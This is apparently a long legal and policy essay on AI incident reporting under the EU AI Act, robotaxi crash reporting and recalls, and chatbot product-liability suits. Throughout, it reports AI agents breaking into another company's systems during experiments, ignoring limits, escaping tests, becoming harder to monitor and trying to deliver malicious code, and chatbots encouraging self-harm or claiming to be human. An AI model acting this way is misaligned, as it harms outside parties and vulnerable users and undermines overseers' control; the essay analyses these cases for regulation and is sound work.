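In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Under the text of the Act and the code, whether an incident must be reported could depend on luck in at least two ways.

Whether the code's five-day reporting deadline applies depends partly on whether the company has signed the code. OpenAI had signed it, and a cyberattack that reached another company's production systems easily fits the five-day category. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were involved in the attack, so its first report would have been due by 25 July, ten days sooner than under a 15-day rule like California's.

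The five-day rule might even have required a report before the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that something had taken over an internal software service. If they knew that their agents were responsible, and if a takeover inside the company counts as a serious breach, a report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. Both conditions are doubtful, but SB 53 would not have required a report at that stage under any reading.

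A company that has not signed the code of practice can rely on the Act's own definition, which does not mention cybersecurity. A regulator would have to argue that copying four private code repositories did serious harm to property, even though Hugging Face still had the code, or that the stolen material included personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. Either argument might succeed, but a company that did not want to report could dispute both. This matters because Meta's Muse Spark was among the models that broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

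### Models that never reach the market

The other uncertainty is whether the Act covers the model at all. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The duties fall on "providers", defined as companies that place a model on the market. As 虎嗅网 points out, these definitions could leave an unreleased model outside the rules, however dangerous it is.

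OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that carried out most of the break-in, so on a literal reading of the AI Act, the prototype was not a general-purpose AI model. GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part, but if that model was on the EU market by then, its part was enough to make the incident reportable. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the same attack.

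Two rules give good reason for a broader reading. Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin before training ends. Neither rule would make much sense if the law did not cover a model until it reached the market. But both might apply only to models being developed for the market, which the prototype was not.

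Recital 97 of the Act, discussed in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), provides a better argument for covering the prototype. The recital exempts some models that a company uses only internally, but not models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

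This argument is strongest for a model that employees use every day, for instance to write the company's products, because such a model is no longer just a research project, and weakest for a prototype used only in experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in the middle of an experiment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission's inquiries have raised the same question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

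The gap is a problem because companies test their most capable models, often with safeguards switched off, before releasing them. A fairly small amendment could close it by requiring any company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market to report serious incidents involving any of its models, released or not. The capability trigger would then determine which companies must report, regardless of which model caused the harm. The leading American developers would be covered, but a company that had never released anything in the EU would still be exempt.

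### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The break-in therefore happened three weeks before OpenAI could have faced a penalty for failing to report it.

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

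The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). An incident rule depends on the developer noticing an event and recognising its importance, so the channel could help when staff see a warning that their leaders miss, as happened at OpenAI.

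*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. 虎嗅网 reports more than 30 recipients. In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

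These questions cover much more than a single incident report would: they address both incidence and whether the companies could still detect a bad propensity if a model had one. But the companies supply the answers. In an open letter to EU leaders that month, three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results, and to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

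Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text as of 27 July shows no change to the 10^25 presumption, the procedure for contesting it, the definition of a serious incident or the exclusion for research models.

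## Crash reports and recalls for self-driving cars

California's and the EU's rules on AI incidents are too new to have much of a track record, but the United States has an older rule for self-driving cars. Since June 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving these cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Road incidents have since led to investigations, recalls of whole fleets and the suspension of one company's permits.

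### What companies must report

NHTSA's order applies to a list of companies, 106 of them in 2026. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, even if the system handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

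The deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) depend on the result of the crash.

| Result | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
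| Smaller damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash, which includes an unverified claim in a news story or a lawsuit. Under SB 53, it runs from when the developer discovers an incident, which gives a company more room to argue that it was still investigating. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. It also publishes most of each report, while California keeps reports about frontier models out of its public records.

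The amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 relaxed the order. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update those reports. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and file a monthly report even when they had nothing to report. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), written to justify renewing the order, the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the companies' work from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

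Not much seems to have been lost. The main gap is minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car. If a robotaxi brakes too abruptly and the driver behind bumps into it, causing $500 of damage, nobody has to report it to NHTSA, although repeated crashes of this kind could reveal a fault.

The system is also cheap. NHTSA expects companies to file about 9,574 reports a year, at a total labour cost of roughly $2.4 million. Its staff can review most reports in about 15 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing all of them would take about 2,400 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job.

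### How incidents lead to recalls

A crash report does not by itself oblige a company to change anything. NHTSA staff look for patterns in the reports and can open an investigation, in which they demand more data. Federal law requires a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. For robotaxis, a recall usually means new software or limits on where the cars may drive. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a "recall query".

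Incidence therefore triggers the investigation, but the recall depends on a judgement about what the cars will do in similar situations. In one recall report, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described the defect by stating that in some circumstances a car "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". This is a statement about propensity that gives a behaviour and a situation but no rate.

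A defect can exist before anybody is hurt. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded road in San Antonio but did not stop, and was swept away. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after this single event, which caused no injuries.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

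Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, which CalMatters (2023) identified as NHTSA, and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

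One of the DMV's two grounds was that the cars were unsafe, because the attempt to pull over indicated that they "may lack the ability" to respond properly when a crash involves a pedestrian. The DMV inferred this lack of capability from one incident. That is reasonable when every car runs the same software, since another car would probably do the same thing in the same situation.

The other ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video, but connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. It also found that the employees had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because the company's first reports under the standing order had left out the dragging too.

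Another driver caused the original collision, and without the second movement the case against Cruise would have been much weaker. The best evidence of that movement was in Cruise's own cameras and logs. Any incidence rule depends on evidence that companies hold, so it needs a separate penalty for incomplete reports. Otherwise a company can gain by making an incident sound harmless.

To get its permits back, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. The incident triggered the suspension, but a month without another one could not have ended it, because the cars were no longer driving without a human. Days after the suspension, Cruise also grounded its driverless cars everywhere else, Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

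### Waymo, school buses and closed lanes

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and in some cars it began to determine that the car was in the bus's way and should move. The cars could recognise a school bus and stop for one, so a test of those skills would not have detected the change in what they tended to do next.

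The first known event was on 22 September. According to Michigan Public (2025), a media report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. A television station in Atlanta had shown a Waymo car driving around a bus, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. None of these events was a crash, so the standing order did not require Waymo to report them. NHTSA could act because the order leaves it free to consider incidents without a crash.

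Waymo installed new software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

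Waymo's comparison with humans may well be right. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus had its signals on, the worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. But being better than careless drivers is a poor reason to leave a known software fault in place, because a company can correct the fault in its whole fleet at once, whereas the police must deal with human drivers one at a time.

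On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions on which Waymo cars drove into construction zones: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Counting incidents can mislead, since 13 events on three days are closer to three independent failures than to 13. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

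*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused an injury or collision. California nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It still had no lasting remedy at the end of November.

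In both cases regulators acted on near misses, which SB 53 mostly ignores. The company's evidence that it had fixed the fault was also inadequate both times, which became clear only after more driving. This was tolerable because nobody was hurt in the further incidents.

### The 275-million-mile problem

Regulators can act on a pattern of near misses without knowing how safe the cars are overall. Showing that they are at least as safe as human drivers takes far more data. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how much. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse takes *n* miles without a death, where

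*n* = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. More common events need much less driving:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Waymo's published data covered 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, up from 96 million three months earlier. At that pace, the total would reach 275 million around the end of 2026. The fleet has grown by almost half since the school-bus recall, so Waymo has probably already passed 275 million miles.

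The calculated distance is enough only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes deaths that a given driver could not have prevented. Counting this death raises the 3.00 in the formula to 4.74 and the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

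The evidence on injuries is already much stronger. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and its mileage is easily large enough to detect a difference of that size. The remaining doubts are about whether the comparison is fair, for instance whether the human figures come from similar roads.

Software updates further weaken the evidence about deaths. At Waymo's 2025 pace of about 2.4 million miles a week, a version used for ten weeks covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier versions are still relevant, but an update can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did.

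### Would the same approach work for general-purpose AI?

Incidence is a workable trigger for robotaxis partly because small events are frequent and resemble the serious ones. A car that drives past a stopped school bus is making an error that could kill a child. AI agents also produce many small events. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra about once in 1,600 coding tasks. An agent that files a real visa application without permission is ignoring a limit, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Weapons are different because, if a model helps somebody make a pathogen, the first event that outsiders notice may be the attack.

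Robotaxi companies also know how far their cars have driven, although the standing order does not require them to report the mileage. NHTSA expects 3,704 initial reports a year about Level 2 systems and 2,810 five-day reports about automated ones, but without mileage these counts don't show which systems are safer. The developer of a hosted model can count tasks, but a task might be correcting a sentence or programming unsupervised for a week, so a useful count would have to separate the kinds of work. Nobody knows the total number of tasks for models that people download and run on their own computers.

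The human baseline is harder to reproduce. Governments have counted road deaths for decades, but no one knows how often a programmer stuck on an assigned task breaks into another company. Regulators could find a baseline for work in which they already count people's mistakes, such as reading medical scans. For other work, they could compare a model with its predecessor, which would show whether behaviour was improving but not whether it was acceptable.

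Car crashes are also easy to see and trace. They leave damaged vehicles and often witnesses, the car has a licence plate, and the buses in Austin had their own cameras. Some harms from AI, such as sabotaged research code, might go unnoticed for months. Even when Hugging Face detected its intruders, it could not tell whose they were. GovAI recommends identifying marks for agents and compulsory record-keeping, which would make AI harms easier to see and trace.

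Self-driving cars and AI models differ most in how much damage one event can do. A car crash usually kills a few people at most, and the company can then ground the fleet or change its software. Waymo updated all the affected cars within two weeks in both the school-bus recall and the June freeway recall. A developer that hosts its own model could act even faster, so a similar system of reports and recalls could work reasonably well for everyday misconduct by AI agents. The system is poorly suited to events that could kill thousands of people, and also to models whose weights are already public, since no recall can reach every copy of those models.

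## Product liability and the chatbot lawsuits

Product liability law lets people sue over harm from defective products. It depends partly on incidence, because a person generally has to be injured to get compensation, whereas Waymo recalled thousands of cars over faults that had not injured anyone. Injury alone is usually not enough to win, however. The injured person usually also has to show that the product was dangerous in a way its maker could have foreseen, and often that a safer design was available.

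Not every kind of harm can support a claim. Because New York law requires a physical injury, one federal court dismissed claims that online platforms were addictive, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

### What makes a product defective

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law made by judges. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises such law in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) recognises three kinds of defect:

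- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect is in every copy. A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and without it the product is not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced those risks.

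Every copy of a released model has the same weights, so most complaints about a chatbot's behaviour concern its design or its warnings. A plaintiff could argue that a model has a manufacturing defect if it breaks its developer's published rules, because it departs from what the developer intended. Courts would probably treat that as a design problem too, because every copy departs in the same way.

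Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger against the design's benefits and the cost of a safer alternative.

States differ on which test applies. In California a plaintiff can use either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and does not require proof of a safer alternative design.

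For a chatbot, the risk-utility test is largely a comparison of propensities. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 10 of every 100,000 conversations with distressed users. A more cautious version does so in 1, but breaks off 5,000 harmless conversations, some of which would have helped. A jury would have to decide whether preventing nine dangerous conversations justifies cutting off 5,000 harmless ones. It could not settle this by looking only at the chatbot's general ability or the single death that led to the lawsuit.

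A maker also has to allow for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under someone standing on it may be defective even if its label forbids this. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A user's own carelessness can still reduce the compensation.

Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller must warn customers of a substantial risk even after the sale if it can identify and reach them and the danger justifies the burden of warning them. It has no general duty to recall the product unless a regulator orders it to, but if it starts a recall voluntarily, it must use reasonable care. These rules suit goods that have left the maker's control. The developer of a hosted chatbot keeps control of it, so a court might reasonably expect the developer to correct a known fault as well as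 warn people about it.

### The law of animals

Courts dealt with dangerous tendencies in animals long before software. Their rules, which the American Law Institute restated in its volume on physical and emotional harm, come close to using all three triggers.

| Animal | When its keeper is liable for an injury | Nearest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A tiger, or another wild animal of a dangerous kind | However careful the keeper was | Capability, judged by kind |
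| A dog whose keeper knows, or has reason to know, that it is abnormally dangerous | However careful the keeper was, if that tendency caused the injury | Propensity |
| Any other dog | Only if the keeper was negligent | Incidence, plus carelessness |

A tiger's owner is liable on the same terms whether the animal is tame or savage, so nobody has to test the particular tiger. Its species is a proxy for what it can do and is likely to do, much as the use of 10^26 operations in training is a proxy for a model's capability.

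Lawyers often call the rule for dogs the "one-bite rule", because an earlier bite is the usual proof that the owner knew the dog was dangerous. But near misses can also prove the tendency, as when a dog regularly lunges at visitors and its chain stops it just in time. Many states have since made it easier for victims to win. In California and Florida, for example, an owner can be liable for a dog's first bite even if the owner had no warning.

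The analogy is helpful for seeing how the triggers can work together, but it fails in several ways:

- A dog's tendency must be abnormal for its category, and people have thousands of years' experience of normal dogs. If every chatbot flatters its users, no chatbot is abnormal, however much harm the flattery does. The second Restatement treated the dangerousness of bulls as normal for much the same reason.
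- Animal law holds the keeper liable, not the breeder. The developer of a hosted chatbot is in effect both, but when people run a downloaded model themselves, the developer has no leash to hold.
- A dog can bite only the people near it. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can harm many of them through a tendency that appears in one conversation in a million.
- An owner can't redesign a tiger, whereas a developer chooses how to train its model and can change its behaviour overnight.

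The last difference matters most because it makes product liability a better fit for AI than the rules for animals. In a product liability case, the court considers whether the maker could have sold something safer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida bases its account on her complaint, which the judge had to assume was true at that stage.

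Garcia alleged that her son became dependent on the app within months and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. The boy talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of these chatbots exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him. Moments before he died, one sent a message urging him to "come home".

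The app had other alleged defects. It did not verify users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. Its chatbots stuttered and appeared to type like people, and many insisted that they were human. Some presented themselves as psychologists or therapists.

The companies argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. In its ruling of 21 May 2025, the court treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, as opposed to the "ideas or expressions within the app". It discussed, among others, a case in which a Lyft driver hit somebody, allegedly because the driver's app was distracting. That complaint also concerned how the app worked rather than any ideas in it.

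The line between design and expression is easy to draw for age checks but much harder to draw for a chatbot's personality. A developer chooses through training how affectionate a chatbot will be, but users experience the result only as words. A propensity to say harmful things is both a design feature and a source of expression, and the court did not fully explain how to separate the two.

The companies also argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims. At that stage, the court was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. It allowed most of the claims to continue, finding that the companies had plausibly created a foreseeable risk they could control. It rejected a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

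No higher court reviewed these conclusions. The trial court refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025 (George Mason University presentation, 2026). In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases. The terms were not public, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Other courts can follow the ruling on products but don't have to, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

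### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim that ChatGPT's design and warnings were defective, under both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

Their central allegation is that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with their son. They also say OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, according to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

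The parents' safer alternative is unusually concrete because they can point to OpenAI's earlier rules. In July 2022 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. By May 2024 they required it not to "change or quit the conversation" and prohibited it from encouraging self-harm, TIME reports. The family alleges that OpenAI weakened the rules again two months before the death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025)). They want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents controls and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

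An earlier rule shows that a different design was possible, but not that it was safer overall. A chatbot that abruptly refuses to talk might leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. A court would need evidence of how people respond to each design, and OpenAI probably has more of it than anyone else.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says ChatGPT directed the boy to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blames his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product and says its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm.

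The claim that this use was unforeseeable looks weak, because a company that prohibits a use and builds a system to detect it has evidently foreseen it. The referrals to crisis services are better evidence for the company, but a chatbot can give good advice many times and still give dangerous encouragement on another occasion. The lawsuit depends on how the chatbot behaved in long conversations with vulnerable teenagers, and whether its behaviour contributed to this death.

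The case is still in its early stages. On 3 February 2026, a judge coordinated it with 11 other suits and stayed them all until a trial judge was assigned (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who petitioned for coordination listed alleged defects common to the cases, including a persistent memory for intimate details, human-like empathy and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

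The main legal questions were still open in May. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). It could also invoke free speech or Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Section 230 seems a poor fit because ChatGPT writes its own replies, but the courts had not settled whether it applies (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

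### Other lawsuits in 2026

No jury appears to have reached a verdict in a chatbot death case by the start of December 2026, but the number of lawsuits has grown quickly, and some involve harm to people who were not users. Plaintiffs in one federal case allege that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. A separate state case concerns her death. On 13 April a judge allowed the federal case to continue alongside the state one, the Daily Journal (2026) reports. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

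These cases raise the question of how specifically a developer must foresee a harm to be liable for it. A developer may be able to foresee that some of its many users will plan violence, but not which ones. In product law, that general risk can be enough to require a safer design, but a duty to warn a particular victim usually requires much more specific knowledge.

On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states also cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state suing over deceptive claims generally does not need to represent an injured person, so it can act earlier than a bereaved family can.

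In November four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies over autonomous attacks by AI agents. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they seek an injunction ordering the companies to change their conduct, rather than damages. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the groups must show such a loss themselves even though they aren't seeking damages.

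### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to newly marketed products. It settles much of the argument in *Garcia* because it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The argument could return in a milder form because the directive's preamble excludes information as such from what counts as a product.

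Like its 1985 predecessor, the directive imposes strict liability on the maker. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The maker can also remain liable for defects that its later updates introduce, or for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

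The harm must be to a person, and companies cannot claim. Harm includes medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. A European teenager's family could sue over a case like Raine, but a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to use a different law.

The biggest change for AI may be in how claimants prove their case. Once a claimant has presented a plausible one, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It must presume a defect if:

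- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may only need to show that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

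Suppose a chatbot urges a user to stop taking prescribed medicine, and the user falls ill. The user could not easily prove why the model gave that advice. If the developer disclosed its test results, the court could see whether the tests had found the same tendency and how often it appeared. If the developer withheld them, the court would presume that the product was defective.

A developer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries can restrict this defence. The developer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough, so it has a strong reason to test for problems that other developers already know how to find. But a developer that never ran a test still has no results to disclose.

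### Does liability discourage testing?

A company's internal tests can become evidence of what it knew. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation, to punish and deter. The court relied partly on Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions.

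Propensity tests could play the same role for AI. If Claude Mythos 5 attacked a business, the victim's lawyers could tell the jury that the model had tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs during a government institute's exercises. Anthropic would then find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

In *Garcia*, an early example, the court held that Google's internal research into the dangers of its chatbots could support a plausible inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that the court could not consider what Google had done about its employees' concerns. By the plaintiff's own account, Google had refused to release its chatbot publicly in 2021, citing its safety policies. That refusal became part of the case against it. Google could have presented its side at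 trial, but a company deciding whether to write down a concern will consider that it may have to do the same.

Deliberate ignorance is less useful than it might seem, though. Strict liability does not require knowledge, and in a negligence case the court asks what a competent maker would have discovered. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a well-known asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test. Actual knowledge mainly affects punitive damages, for which California requires malice, oppression or fraud, including conscious disregard for other people's safety. (TIME's report that the Raines must prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them fits that part of their case, but not strict liability.)

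In some cases, a company would still prefer not to test its chatbot for a harmful tendency. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chatbot has a tendency that would cause $100 million of harm, victims would recover only a quarter of that, and testing costs $2 million.

| Developer's choice | Expected cost if a fix costs $5 million | Expected cost if a fix costs $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $5 million | $5 million |
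| Test, and fix any fault | $3 million | $14 million |
| Test, but leave any fault in place | $7 million, plus possible punitive damages | $7 million, plus possible punitive damages |

The developer gains from testing if the fix is cheap but does best not to test if it is expensive, even though society would gain from spending $14 million to prevent an expected $20 million of harm. Punitive damages make the last option worse, but the underlying problem is that victims don't recover everything they lost. If they did, an untested chatbot would cost the developer $20 million on average, and the developer would test even if the fix was expensive.

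If tests were compulsory, companies could not choose to remain ignorant of the results. Lawmakers could also limit punitive damages for a company that tested in good faith and promptly acted on the results, without limiting compensation. Existing protection is incomplete. Federal courts generally do not allow plaintiffs to use a later safety improvement as proof that the original product was defective, but this rule does not cover earlier tests. California's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability.

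### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and when it costs less to run because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. The table applies these considerations to two kinds of AI harm.

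| Consideration | Injury to a chatbot user | An attack that kills thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk? | Mostly the developer, which favours liability | The developer knows the model, but governments may know more about weapons |
| Could the developer pay? | A large one could, but a start-up might not | Probably not in full |
| Would victims sue successfully? | Often possible, because chat records survive | Doubtful if nobody can show which model helped |
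| Which costs less to run? | Liability, if serious injuries are rare | Regulation costs little compared with the harm |

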